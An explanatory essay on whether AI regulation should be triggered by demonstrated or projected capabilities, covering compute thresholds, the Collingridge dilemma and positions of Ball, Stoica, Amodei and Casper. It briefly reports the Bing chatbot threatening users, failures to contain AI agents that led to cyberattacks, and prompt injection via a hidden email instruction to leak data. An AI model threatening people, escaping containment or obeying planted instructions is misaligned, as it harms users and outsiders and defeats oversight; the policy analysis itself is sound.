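# Regulating AI on Demonstrated or Projected Capabilities

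## What it means to regulate a demonstrated or a projected capability

A legal rule about artificial intelligence (AI) needs a trigger, the fact that makes a duty or restriction apply. The trigger can be a demonstrated capability, which a model has already shown, or a projected one, which is inferred from other facts about the model. Executive Order 14409, which President Donald Trump signed in June 2026, relies on demonstrated capability. Printed in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), it tells US agencies to build a classified test of how well AI models can hack computer systems. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models score high enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners.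 The European Union's AI Act instead projects capability from the amount of computation used in training. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) explains that the Act presumes a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities", even before anyone has tested it, if its developer trained it with more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP, the single calculations a chip performs). The developer must then assess and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents.

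The American trigger is a demonstrated capability, one that a test or real events have shown in an existing model. The European trigger is a proxy for a projected capability, one that people expect a future or untested model to have based on a trend, a theoretical model or expert judgement. Both measures target frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. Choosing between the triggers involves what Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) call an "evidence dilemma" in *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Governments that act too early may entrench rules that do not work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm.

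### Capability, evaluation and uplift

A capability is what an AI model can do when competently prompted and equipped, even if no one has used it that way. A model that can break into a bank's network has that capability even if the model's users only ask it for recipes. A capability evaluation is a structured test of whether a model can do a specified task, often a dangerous one. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) separates competence, which is having a capability, from performance, which is showing it. Testers can observe only performance. A model that breaks into a test network clearly has the capability, but if it fails, it may lack the skill, or the testers may have prompted it badly or given it poor tools. A rule that applies only after a capability is demonstrated therefore also depends on how hard someone tried to demonstrate it.

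Passing a test does not by itself make a model dangerous, because a web search may provide the same help. Researchers use "uplift" to mean how much better people do a task with an AI model than with other available tools. For harmful tasks, *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) defines it as the marginal advantage that a determined user gains over public documents, search engines and ordinary software. If, hypothetically, 30 of 100 novices completed a risky laboratory procedure with a search engine and 40 of 100 completed it with a model, the uplift would be ten percentage points. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as a main label because the word implies an improvement that the evidence does not always support.

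The added danger a developer finds in a new model depends on what it compares the model with. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) reports that developers use different baselines. A company that compares its model with rival models already on sale will usually find less added danger than one that compares it with a library.

### Four triggers, from early to late

A rule based on a forecast applies earliest, before any model has the dangerous capability that officials expect. *The Closing Window* (2026) considers a regime of this type, in which governments would prohibit every training run above a set amount of computing and move large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres. People could keep using existing models, on the ground that these are not catastrophically dangerous. The threshold is an amount of computing, but the reason for a ban, rather than just closer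 scrutiny, is a belief about models that nobody has trained. The paper argues for acting this early because preventing the training of a catastrophically dangerous model would take far fewer resources than finding and monitoring even the small clusters that could run it once it exists.

A proxy threshold uses something easy to measure in place of the capability itself, most often training compute, the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model. It can apply as soon as the developer plans a large enough run. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) concedes that tying scrutiny directly to capabilities would target it better. But people often learn what a model can do only after its developer has trained or even released it, and by then somebody may have misused or stolen it. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) adds that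 evaluations miss dangers nobody thought to test for. It proposes giving them a secondary role, checking periodically that the compute threshold is still set at the right level.

What a proxy gains in earliness it loses in accuracy. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes a useful threshold as a compromise between what ought to attract scrutiny and what regulators can measure, and notes that most risks rise smoothly while a threshold draws a sharp line. Developers can also get around the line. *Beyond Training* (2026) lists four techniques, which it takes from Pistillo and Villalobos, for building a model with frontier capabilities below a compute threshold:

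- fine-tuning a smaller model that already exists
- reusing components of older models
- expanding an existing model
- spending far more computing than usual when the model answers

Bengio and colleagues report that improvements increasingly come from work done after initial training, which makes the number of training operations a weaker guide to capability than it once was.

A trigger based on demonstrated capability can take effect only after a model exists and someone has tested it. Companies usually write such triggers as capability thresholds, levels of performance that call for particular safeguards. Someone still has to decide which test score is dangerous, and that requires a forecast of the harm that could follow. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* points out that these thresholds are a proxy, since they measure what a model can do and leave out how likely and how severe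 the harm would be. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) tries to fix this for misuse by starting from expected harm and working back to the capability that would produce it. It arrives at a minimum threshold for hacking, with large uncertainties, but for biological weapons it still lacks expert estimates of how much a model helps at each stage.

Real cases can also fall between a projection and a demonstration. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies released models with additional safeguards because their tests could no longer rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. The companies added these safeguards even though nobody had shown that the models had this capability.

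The latest trigger for regulation is harm that has already occurred. Waiting for harm gives the firmest evidence, but by then the people the regulation was meant to protect have been hurt. Criminal law mostly works this way. Executive Order 14409, for example, directs the attorney general to prioritise prosecutions of people who use AI to access or damage computers illegally.

### Licensing and liability

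Licensing requires official permission before an activity may proceed. Liability is a legal duty to pay for harm after it has happened. *Generative AI as Digital Media* (2025) reports that legal scholars commonly contrast rules that may prevent harm with lawsuits that compensate for it. Licensing is only loosely tied to forecasts, and liability to accidents, because the legal instrument and the trigger are separate choices.

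A government could require a licence for any training run above a compute threshold, allow any training but require a licence to release a model that has passed a hacking test, or introduce licences for a whole industry after a disaster. *Certified Safe* (2024) proposes "gated approvals" for frontier AI, in which a developer needs official consent to proceed. Executive Order 14409 expressly declines to authorise any mandatory licence, and the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes voluntary oversight that stops short of formal licensing. The report adds that the administration had required Anthropic, an AI developer, to suspend access to a model with advanced hacking abilities. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) calls the outcome a de facto licensing system. If that is right, the licensing is based on a demonstrated capability.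 Outsiders would struggle to say which demonstration counts, because an official gave no details of the metrics when the White House finalised its tests in August (Rozen, 2026, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*).

Courts always impose liability after harm occurs, but they judge conduct that came before it. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes proposals such as California's bill SB 1047, which relied on negligence. A developer whose customers used a model to hurt third parties would be liable only if it had fallen below the required standard of care. Lawmakers could base that standard on a compute threshold, the results of the developer's own tests, or what a careful company ought to have foreseen. *Certified Safe* doubts that liability is enough for frontier AI, because possible harms are so hard to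 predict that the prospect of paying for them will not make developers careful enough.

### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, described the difficulty of choosing between early and late triggers for technology in general in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). A society can avoid a technology's bad effects only if it knows what they are and can still change the technology, but both are rarely true at once. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) quotes Collingridge as writing, "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen." By the time the need is plain, change has become slow and expensive.

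Croy (1996) retells Collingridge's example of the car in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*. In 1908 a government could easily have changed how people designed and used cars, but nobody could have predicted air pollution or the trouble with leaded petrol. Decades later everyone could see the problems, but cars had become hard to change. Collingridge called the early difficulty the "prediction horn" of the dilemma and the late one the "control horn". Technologies become entrenched because other things grow up around them, and changing the technology then means changing those things too.

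Collingridge thought control was still possible if people gave up on prediction and made decisions that are easy to correct, meaning that a mistake can be discovered quickly and cheaply and undone at little cost. Genus and Stirling's *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* draws related advice from his work, such as keeping several technical options open and preferring options with low fixed costs when nobody knows the cost of correcting a mistake. Croy reasonably objects that easy correction costs money, and nobody can say how much to spend on it without some idea of how frequent and severe the mistakes will be. In 1908, for example, nobody could have estimated the cost of a system for monitoring air pollution. Some prediction is therefore unavoidable, and Croy thinks most technologies allow it to some degree.

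The historical record is also less discouraging than the dilemma suggests. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the *UCLA Law Review*, argues that knowledge of a technology's risks and the ability to control them vary independently. Engineers could not fully calculate the risks of nuclear power, yet regulators managed them fairly well, partly because a few competent organisations ran the plants. The article places AI in a harder group of loosely defined technologies, where regulators easily target the wrong thing. That judgement seems to fit the use of AI better than the training of frontier models, which only a few companies can do.

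### A simple model of acting and waiting

The trade-off is easier to examine with numbers. The model here is this text's own illustration and simplifies heavily. Acting now costs C and is assumed to prevent the harm. Waiting costs nothing unless the dangerous capability arrives, which happens with probability p. If it does, the government acts then, at cost c. Late action is in time with probability q, and otherwise society suffers a harm L. The expected cost of waiting is

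p × [c + (1 − q) × L]

Let p = 0.2, L = 100 and C = c = 5. If late action is in time nine times out of ten (q = 0.9), waiting costs 0.2 × (5 + 10) = 3, less than the 5 for acting now. If late action is in time only half the time (q = 0.5), waiting costs 0.2 × (5 + 50) = 11, more than twice the cost of acting now. The two options cost the same at q = 0.8.

That break-even point shifts a lot when the other numbers change. Each row below changes one number and keeps the rest the same.

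| Change | Value of q above which waiting is cheaper |
|---|---|
| None | 0.80 |
| Capability less likely (p = 0.1) | 0.55 |
| Capability more likely (p = 0.5) | 0.95 |
| Harm ten times larger (L = 1,000) | 0.98 |
| Late action dearer (c = 20) | 0.95 |
| Early action dearer (C = 20) | 0.05 |

The control horn of Collingridge's dilemma corresponds here to a higher c and a lower q. The dispute over triggers is largely about p, q and the costs. Two people who both dread the harm can still disagree completely if one thinks an early rule would cost 5 and the other, who counts delayed medicines and jobs, thinks it would cost 20.

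Assuming that early action works makes acting now look better than it is, because a rule written in ignorance may miss its target. Suppose the early rule prevents the harm only nine times out of ten, with no second attempt. Acting now then costs 5 + 0.2 × 0.1 × 100 = 7, and the break-even q falls to 0.7.

Waiting also lets people learn, which the formula leaves out. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) analyzes this for climate policy, where a planner must decide how far to cut emissions without knowing how strongly the climate responds to them. If waiting for a better estimate adds no cost, it lowers the average total cost by an amount proportional to the uncertainty the estimate removes. The book then adds a penalty that makes late cuts more expensive, and if the penalty is large enough, acting now is better. By analogy, waiting to regulate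 AI is worthwhile only if the evidence improves faster than the options for acting disappear.

Some of that evidence comes only from building the technology. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, model a firm that learns about a technology both by letting time pass and by scaling it up, so a complete halt would cut off part of the learning. They prove that an adaptive speed limit, a cap on the technology's growth rate that the regulator adjusts over time, gives the best worst-case guarantee however the firm learns and whatever its preferences. With such a limit, a regulator can control the pace of development as well as decide whether to act now or wait.

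## The case for waiting until a capability is demonstrated

California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, was a bill to prevent catastrophic harm from future AI models. Dean Ball, an AI policy writer, opposed it partly because he thought it came too early. In *The Timing of AI Regulation*, an essay in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, he argued that lawmakers should wait until someone had demonstrated the danger more clearly, so that they could write a law for the most likely risks instead of "stabbing in the dark". Ball did not think the danger was imaginary, and wrote that he would not necessarily be shocked if the evidence appeared soon.

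He asked what a person must believe to think that waiting would be too late, and listed three things:

1. Future models will leap from causing little harm to causing catastrophes, on the scale of $500 million in damage.
2. Nobody will control those models properly.
3. Policymakers will stay indifferent while this happens, over perhaps 6 to 18 months.

On this reasoning, anyone who doubts one of the three beliefs can wait. Ball conceded that all three could be true together but thought it unlikely. But a low probability doesn't by itself justify waiting, because people often insure themselves against unlikely disasters. Suppose an early rule would do 5 units of harm, and waiting would do 100 if all three beliefs are right. If each belief has an even chance of being right and the three are independent, all three hold one time in eight. The expected harm from waiting is then 12.5 units, well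 above the 5 from the early rule. His argument therefore requires the three chances to be much lower than even or early rules to be very burdensome, and he argued for both.

### Whether harm could arrive in one leap

Ball found the leap the easiest of the three to believe. The damage from a cyberattack depends on the size and value of the target as well as the attacker's skill, so a model that becomes barely good enough to break into a valuable, badly defended system could do great damage at once. He also thought that a model able to assist with biological weapons might help a motivated group make a nastier version of the COVID-19 virus, although he considered this danger somewhat overrated because making a weapon takes equipment and many physical steps.

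In *Base AI Policy on Evidence, Not Existential Angst* (2024), Martin Casado, an investor at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, pointed out that many people had called OpenAI's early language model GPT-2 too dangerous to release. He wrote that companies had since run far more powerful models for years with little effect on security threats. People had also feared that deepfakes would skew the 2024 US presidential election, but he knew of no meaningful example.

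Casado concluded that lawmakers should regulate only marginal risk. The term usually means the added danger that comes with uplift, but Casado defined it more narrowly, as a new class of risk that requires "a paradigmatic shift in policy". He thought early internet worms met this standard because they were a new kind of threat that older policies did not cover. A model that made a familiar kind of hacking ten times cheaper would add marginal risk in the usual sense but might not meet his standard, so a law that used his definition would take effect later.

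GPT-2 was too weak to do the harm people feared. False alarms about weak models are a reason to distrust the people who raised them, but we can learn little from them about when a stronger model will become dangerous. Anthropic's Mythos, which the company unveiled in April 2026 and made available to only a few users because of its hacking abilities, is the obvious candidate for such a model. Under Casado's approach, regulators should pay attention when a model shows a new ability, as Mythos did. That works if the first demonstration takes place in a developer's test and not in an attack.

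### Whether developers would keep control

Ball saw four ways in which people could lose control of a dangerous model, and thought each of them unlikely.

- **A leading model could be open from the start**, so that anyone could download it. But closed-model companies led the field, and somebody would have to spend billions of dollars on a catastrophic model and then give it away.
- **A closed developer could police its users badly.** But a company that runs a model on its own servers can watch what people do with it. OpenAI had already announced that it had caught Chinese, Russian and Iranian actors misusing its models. Ball admitted that nobody had good statistics on how quickly companies notice misuse.
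- **Open developers could copy a dangerous closed model.** But Meta and Mistral had investors, employees and public reputations to think about, and Meta had published detailed safety tests of its Llama 3.1 model.
- **A malicious group could build its own model.** But terrorists would struggle to find the resources, and a hostile government would not care about a lawsuit from California's attorney general.

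The events of summer 2026 weakened the argument about closed developers. *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process* (MacCarthy and Beier, 2026) reports that badly designed experiments on unreleased models led to cyberattacks against Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and against government websites in Australia and the United States. LawAI (2026), the website of the Institute for Law & AI, lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute among the organisations that disclosed serious failures to contain AI agents. Ball had considered customers who misuse a released model, but monitoring customers doesn't help when a developer's own test goes wrong.

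Defenders of waiting can reply that these incidents are the early evidence they said would appear. Lawmakers now know of a specific failure and can write a rule for it, and MacCarthy and Beier ask for a rule on the safety of the development process itself. This is a fair reply, but the evidence came from harm to Hugging Face and the governments concerned.

Ball's expectations about open models have also held up imperfectly. In 2024 he doubted that the Chinese government would want a catastrophic model to exist, because it would threaten China as much as anyone else. According to *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*, a June 2026 interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, he had wrongly predicted that by the end of March the Chinese company DeepSeek would stop releasing its top model openly. He still expected this to happen eventually, but thought the Chinese state had so far worried more about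 jobs than about catastrophes. His other point still holds, because a California statute could not have bound DeepSeek either.

Ball's list leaves out theft. A criminal group or foreign government that steals a closed model avoids the cost of training it, and an early American law could have helped prevent such theft by requiring developers to guard their models. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposes such security standards in his 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*.

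### Whether governments would stay indifferent

Ball's last point, which he called perhaps the most contentious, was that government could act quickly and forcefully once it had evidence of danger. He noted that during the COVID-19 pandemic the US government took radical control of the economy and daily life within weeks, and spent trillions of dollars. He thought it could use the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence, to seize a developer's computers and intellectual property. He also expected California's legislature, which had nearly enacted SB 1047 without any compelling evidence of danger, to do far more once it had some.

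But waiting can fail even if every government cares a great deal, because they may still act too slowly or do the wrong thing. Amodei, who runs one of the companies that would be regulated, writes that Congress can take several years to act, and that in this time AI could go from an amusing toy to something like a country of geniuses.

In 2026 the executive branch moved faster than that. *The Mythos Moment and the Reordering of AI Governance*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, dates Executive Order 14409 to 2 June. On 12 June the Commerce Department restricted exports of Mythos and of Fable, the version Anthropic had released to the public, and it lifted the restriction on 30 June. In Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, a supporter of AI oversight asked what evidence the government had for cutting off the models. Ball had predicted something similar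 in his 2024 essay, writing that the federal government "tends to lash out aggressively" when it feels threatened. That is a good reason to doubt both that the government would stay indifferent and that it would wait for the evidence and then write a careful law.

### What early rules cost

Ball also argues that a rule written too early is likely to be a bad one. On the 80,000 Hours podcast in September 2025, he gave the example of AI systems that learn new skills while in use. Developers might achieve this by letting a model take in much more text at once, in which case the rules would hardly need to change. Or the model might keep updating its own weights, the internal numbers that determine its behaviour, so that a model that passed a safety test in January could be quite different by June. Ball did not want to write either assumption into law.

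He also expected training-compute thresholds "to age really poorly". *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposed laws that cover large AI developers instead of particular models or uses. In the version that Wiblin, the podcast's host, described in a written summary of the interview, the law would cover companies based on how much they spend on research and development. This may well be a better target, but it is still a proxy threshold and would apply to a company before anyone had shown that its models were dangerous.

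Bad rules are also hard to remove. "Regulation invites path dependency," Ball said on the podcast, meaning that early choices narrow the later ones. He thought widely available open models might prevent a few AI companies from becoming too powerful and feared that regulation would harm those models, though he acknowledged that they might turn out to be terrible. His worry resembles Collingridge's point about cars, except that here the law becomes entrenched along with the technology.

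Small companies may suffer most, because a fixed cost of compliance takes a larger share of a small budget. This objection has less force against SB 1047, since by Ball's account the bill would not have applied to any model then publicly available. Restrictions that arrive late can be just as hard on small firms. Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) warned that limits on access to Mythos concentrate control over AI. Ball, quoted in Willison (2026), also said that every week of delay hurts developers, because they recover much of the cost of training in the few months after a model's release.

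Ball's broadest worry was precedent. He expected many promising technologies to appear in the coming decade and did not want lawmakers to get used to regulating on speculation. Yet he accepts early action in some cases. On the podcast he praised US standards for quantum-resistant encryption, which officials adopted before anyone had built a quantum computer able to break existing encryption. Mathematics makes that threat nearly certain and the remedy clear. He put biosecurity and cyber defence in the same group, with somewhat less precision. He seems to judge early action by how well people understand the threat, and a demonstration is only one way to gain that understanding.

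Wiblin challenged Ball on delay, arguing that rules passed a little early give officials time to build up staff, see how the rules work and fix them, and that the perfect moment may never come because AI will keep changing. Ball answered that democratic governments are meant to react to events, and that a policy affecting many people needs more confidence than a private bet does. He would invest his own money on a forecast he was 60 or 70 per cent sure of, but he would not recommend a law on it. He treats doing nothing as the safe default, but whether it is safe depends on how bad the harm would be, even if laws require more confidence than private bets.

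### Regulating conduct instead of capability

Ball would regulate once a model has a dangerous capability. Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and executive chairman of the AI companies Databricks and Anyscale, thinks capability is the wrong thing to regulate even after a test has demonstrated it. In *We don't imprison humans preemptively based on the capability to commit crime*, Stoica (2026) argues that everyone is capable of crime, but the law punishes people only for crimes they commit.

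Stoica argues that testing before release cannot work, because nobody can list in advance all the tasks, tools and settings a general-purpose model will face, including tools that do not exist yet. He would have independent assessors watch how AI systems behave in use, and would require more of systems that have more autonomy and reach more people. Anything illegal for a person to do would also be illegal to do with AI, and regulation would go no further than that. He warns that heavier burdens would favour established companies over startups and open-source developers.

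His analogy has a weakness, because a test before release is more like a driving test than a prison sentence. Stoica himself notes that society both qualifies drivers and doctors in advance and holds them responsible afterwards. He accepts testing as a baseline but objects to regulators relying on it too much. The summer's incidents are a harder problem for him, because an unreleased model harmed outsiders before anyone could have observed it in ordinary use. Stoica could extend his monitoring to the developer's own laboratory, but regulators would then be acting before release, which his approach was supposed to make less important.

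Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton computer scientists, reach a related conclusion in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did, and they prioritise resilience over trying to keep dangerous models out of the wrong hands. Resilience means limiting the damage when something goes wrong and recovering quickly, mostly through defences outside the model. For example, when an AI is asked to write a persuasive email, the request doesn't show whether the email is for marketing or fraud, but an email provider can filter out the fraud. They also consider restrictions on access brittle, since one leaked model can defeat them.

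Resilience takes time to build, however. The AI commentator thezvi, in *The Once And Future Fable #5*, objects that if attackers and defenders get the same model on the same day, attackers can do a lot of damage before defenders finish patching their software. Defenders would then need the model first, so someone would have to delay the general release. Narayanan and Kapoor's approach handles this problem better if governments strengthen defences before the dangerous model exists. Much of that work, such as fixing insecure software, would be worthwhile even without AI, so its value does not depend on a forecast being right.

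### Producing evidence while waiting

Stoica and Narayanan were among 20 researchers who made the case for evidence-based AI policy in the journal *Science* in July 2025. Their article is easy to mistake for an argument for waiting. They asked governments to act at once in order to obtain the evidence, and warned that others had used appeals to evidence to justify inaction, as the tobacco industry did. Among other measures, they wanted governments to:

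- encourage developers to test models before release and to work with outside testers
- require large AI companies to disclose their safety practices, especially to the public
- collect reports of harm after release
- protect independent researchers who test models in good faith from lawsuits and account bans

These measures need staff, and some need new laws, but they cost far less than a ban or a licence if the feared capability never appears. That makes them attractive to people who disagree about forecasts. Disclosure cannot stop anyone from releasing a dangerous model, but it would help a government notice one sooner.

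The group also counts more than demonstrations as evidence. It notes that health policy relies on controlled trials and observational data, while economic policy also accepts theoretical forecasts. It recommends "if-then" protocols that settle in advance how policy should respond to particular evidence. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) likewise want governments to avoid overregulation for now while they build up their ability to respond.

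### How supporters of waiting have changed their views

Ball's position began to change well before Mythos. About a month after the last amendments to SB 1047, OpenAI released o1-preview, a model trained to reason at length before it answers. Ball tried it and concluded that superhuman coding or mathematics was near. In 2025 he supported SB 53, a narrower California bill that its sponsors wrote as a successor to SB 1047. His other reasons included a better understanding with the AI safety advocates behind the earlier bill. Nobody had shown that o1-preview could cause a catastrophe, but Ball projected a more dangerous capability from the one it had demonstrated. He later said that he had been slightly too optimistic about how fast the method would improve.

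He does not regret opposing SB 1047, because no catastrophe has occurred that the bill would have prevented. One year without a catastrophe is weak evidence that he was right, since even someone who thought the risk serious would have expected most years to pass without one.

After Mythos he went further. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *Aviate, Navigate, Communicate* (2026), he wrote that the model had made powerful newcomers in Washington take advanced AI seriously, and that the state would of course have a major role. But he disliked the role it took, and Hashim's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* quotes him as "fairly confident this is a mistake" about the June executive order. When the administration restricted Mythos and Fable, he argued in Hyperdimensional's *Leviathan Waking* that Congress should pass a law that binds both the industry and the government. The government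 would have to give written reasons and allow appeals, as the Food and Drug Administration must when it rejects a drug, though he said he was not asking for an "FDA for AI". By late June, according to thezvi's summary, he wanted to build on the disclosure laws of California, New York and Illinois, with private auditors checking the companies and the government supervising the auditors.

That same month OpenAI hired Ball to lead a new policy team, Dina (2026) reported in *OpenAI hires Trump's AI architect and Google's Shazeer*. His employer now stands to lose money from delayed releases, but he preferred private oversight before he took the job and has kept the freedom to write publicly. He conceded to The Cognitive Revolution that developers will increasingly make their most consequential decisions, about using models internally and about AI that improves AI, before any public release. A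 rule that applies only at release would miss those decisions.

Amodei took a similar path but reached a different conclusion. In 2023 and 2024 he thought that laws written ahead of time would probably miss the real dangers, so Anthropic supported transparency laws first. Mythos convinced him that "the risks are clearly here". He now wants mandatory outside testing of models above a compute threshold, and he wants governments to be able to block those that pose unacceptable risks. Ball, who looked at the same model, would leave most of the testing to private auditors. Amodei thinks AI may one day need controls as strict as those on nuclear materials, but he still wants governments to wait before imposing them.

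## The case for acting on projected capabilities

Amodei came to support binding rules after seeing what Mythos could do. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues had called for such rules three years earlier, in *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), when by their own account no deployed model yet seemed able to threaten public safety on a large scale. They wanted the rules to cover any model that could have dangerous capabilities, even if nobody had found those capabilities yet. The 24 contributors included employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft as well as academics and policy researchers, and not all of them endorsed every claim. The paper gives three reasons for the rules: developers cannot foresee everything a model will be able to do, they struggle to make a released model safe, and models spread quickly.

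### Three reasons to have rules first

Developers can predict a planned model's overall error rate fairly well, because it falls smoothly as they add computing power and data. Particular skills are harder to predict. As language models grew, several improved quite suddenly at modular arithmetic, unscrambling words and answering questions in Farsi. Researchers dispute how sudden these jumps are, as Anderljung and colleagues acknowledge, but there is less dispute that models can show unexpected abilities after release. Users found that models solved problems better when told to think step by step, and customers can add skills by training a model further on their own data or connecting it to new tools.

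Testing doesn't establish how a model will behave in new situations. *AI governance challenges part 1*, by the European think tank CFG, gives the example of a model that never lies in a hundred tests. The testers know only how it behaved in those hundred situations.

A law that applies only after a capability is demonstrated depends on someone looking for that capability, and no developer has to look unless an earlier rule requires it. Anderljung and colleagues want developers to predict a model's capabilities from small-scale experiments before a large training run, and then to test the model during and after training. But unpredictable capabilities also count against early rules, because if developers can't foresee what a model will be able to do, legislators can't either. Anderljung and colleagues concede that nobody has a rigorous way to tell in advance whether a planned model will be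 dangerous. Their argument supports an early duty to test every very large model much better than it supports an early ban.

Once a model is in use, its developer has to prevent misuse, but attackers keep finding ways around safeguards, for example by hiding an instruction to leak private data in an email that an AI assistant will read. Safeguards often can't separate good uses from bad ones, since writing a company's newsletter takes the same skill as writing a propagandist's leaflet. Developers also can't design safeguards against capabilities they don't know about. Anderljung and colleagues therefore suggest restricting even some models that have passed their tests. If the results leave notable uncertainty, the developer would limit who can receive the model's weights and closely monitor its use for perhaps 12 months, then lift the restrictions if no clear evidence of severe risk had appeared.

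A company that runs a model on its own servers can still patch or withdraw it after something goes wrong, but not once other people have their own copies. In 2023 a leading model cost tens of millions of dollars to create but far less to use, so many more people could afford to misuse one than to build one. Meta gave researchers access to the weights of its LLaMA model on request in February 2023, and within a week users had posted them on several websites. Stanford researchers then spent less than $600 adapting LLaMA to imitate ChatGPT, although later work suggested that the imitation fell short of ChatGPT itself.

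Thieves can also steal a model before its release. I find this the most convincing of the three arguments, and it covers the danger that Ball's list left out. No government can recall a file once people have copied it, so a rule on how developers guard their models has to be in force before any model is worth stealing.

Yet fast copying also limits what one country's early rule can achieve, because developers abroad may soon build a similar model, and domestic companies may move to avoid the rule. Anderljung and colleagues would apply the rules to any model that people in the country can use, wherever its developer is based. This would protect the rest of the world less than the domestic market, because a criminal abroad could still use a model that isn't available in the United States.

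Their enforcement proposals range from voluntary certification to licences for releasing, and perhaps for developing, a frontier model. They included development partly because companies use models internally before releasing them, a concern that events in the summer of 2026 bore out. But they thought licences were right only for the riskiest activities, where evidence suggests a potential for large-scale harm and milder rules seem inadequate. They warned that licensing the models of 2023 could burden developers more than the risk justified, and that premature government action could make bad rules hard to change. So they too would wait before requiring licences, but for evidence of potential harm rather than for harm to occur.

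### Why evidence may come late or slanted

Waiting for evidence makes sense only if the evidence arrives in time and gives a fair picture. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, doubt that it will. One reason is that companies choose what to disclose. After Microsoft launched its Bing chatbot in February 2023, users found that it sometimes threatened them. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on its causes, though such a report could have helped other developers.

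Researchers also study what they can measure. They can easily train a model to stop making hostile remarks about a group, but the model still shows subtler prejudice in the words and ideas it associates with different people. Even tests meant to measure safety may not do so. Casper and colleagues cite Ren and colleagues, who found that many such tests mostly reflected a model's general capability.

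Unprecedented harms produce no data until they happen. The space shuttle Challenger had flown nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986, and Casper and colleagues think those successes made engineers more likely to neglect safety warnings. The research community also has biases. Abeba Birhane and colleagues examined 100 influential machine-learning papers from 2008 to 2019 and found that the papers overwhelmingly expressed values related to performance, with little on users' rights or ethics. Many computer scientists have also worked for large technology companies or taken their money.

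Casper and colleagues compare this with how earlier industries fought regulation. Tobacco and fossil fuel companies funded biased science, then argued that the evidence was too uncertain to act on. The paper presents three unlabelled quotations for readers to identify. One comes from a cancer doctor who testified to Congress on tobacco in 1965, one from a 1990 paper against climate action, and one from a 2024 letter by members of Congress opposing SB 1047. Casper and colleagues also criticise a 2024 article in which 17 researchers called for evidence-based AI policy. Five of them, including Stoica, had company affiliations that the article did not disclose.

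The tobacco comparison shows that an interested party may ask for more evidence in bad faith, but it doesn't show that the danger from AI is real. The US surgeon general reported in 1964 that smoking causes lung cancer, so the industry was disputing harm that researchers had already found. The largest feared harms from AI are still forecasts. The ozone layer is a closer parallel, though Casper and colleagues mention it only briefly. Scientists predicted damage to it before anyone had detected any, and the prediction led people to look for it.

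Their remedy depends on a distinction between two kinds of regulation. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do with AI, as a ban on an ingredient limits what food companies may sell. Process regulation governs how they go about it, as when companies must print nutrition facts on a packet. Ignorance can be a good reason to postpone a ban. It is a poor reason to postpone labelling, because labels reduce the ignorance. Casper and colleagues list 15 process goals, which include making developers:

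- register frontier systems with the government, even those they don't plan to release
- pay for, or at least permit, independent risk assessments and report the findings
- document their computing resources and security measures
- document whether they have a procedure for shutting a system down
- report serious incidents promptly

Casper and colleagues also want protection for whistleblowers, and they want courts to be able to compare a defendant's safety documents with those of its competitors. Several of these goals resemble recommendations made a few months later by the *Science* group, which included Stoica. But that group asked governments to encourage testing before release, while Casper and colleagues would allow governments to require it. In February 2025, Casper and colleagues checked seven governments against their list of goals. The European Union had met the most, and the United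 States had fully met only one, by setting up an AI safety institute. No government let courts compare safety documents across companies.

Compulsory documentation matters because companies have a reason not to write dangers down. Lawyers advise them that an engineer's worried email can help the other side in a lawsuit, and Casper and colleagues note that courts have sometimes ruled against companies that discussed risks in writing. If every large developer must produce the documents, a company gains less by staying silent.

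Casper and colleagues answer two objections. The first is that the rules would burden developers. They reply that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had already publicly committed to the most demanding measures. The second is that disclosure would lead to heavier regulation. They reply that it would do so only if the information persuaded elected officials that heavier regulation was necessary. This second answer is strong, but it doesn't fully meet Ball's point about path dependency, because an agency built to collect reports will have its own staff and ways of working. That drawback seems modest compared with the benefit of knowing what the companies know.

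### Preparing to regulate

In *Radical Optionality* (April 2026), Winter and Bullock start from projected capabilities but recommend few restrictions. They assume there is a real possibility that within ten years AI will change society as much as the Industrial Revolution did. They also assume that nobody knows what such systems will be able to do, that governments will have to oversee them in some way, and that building the necessary expertise takes years. If these assumptions hold, governments should start building that expertise now and keep their choices open.

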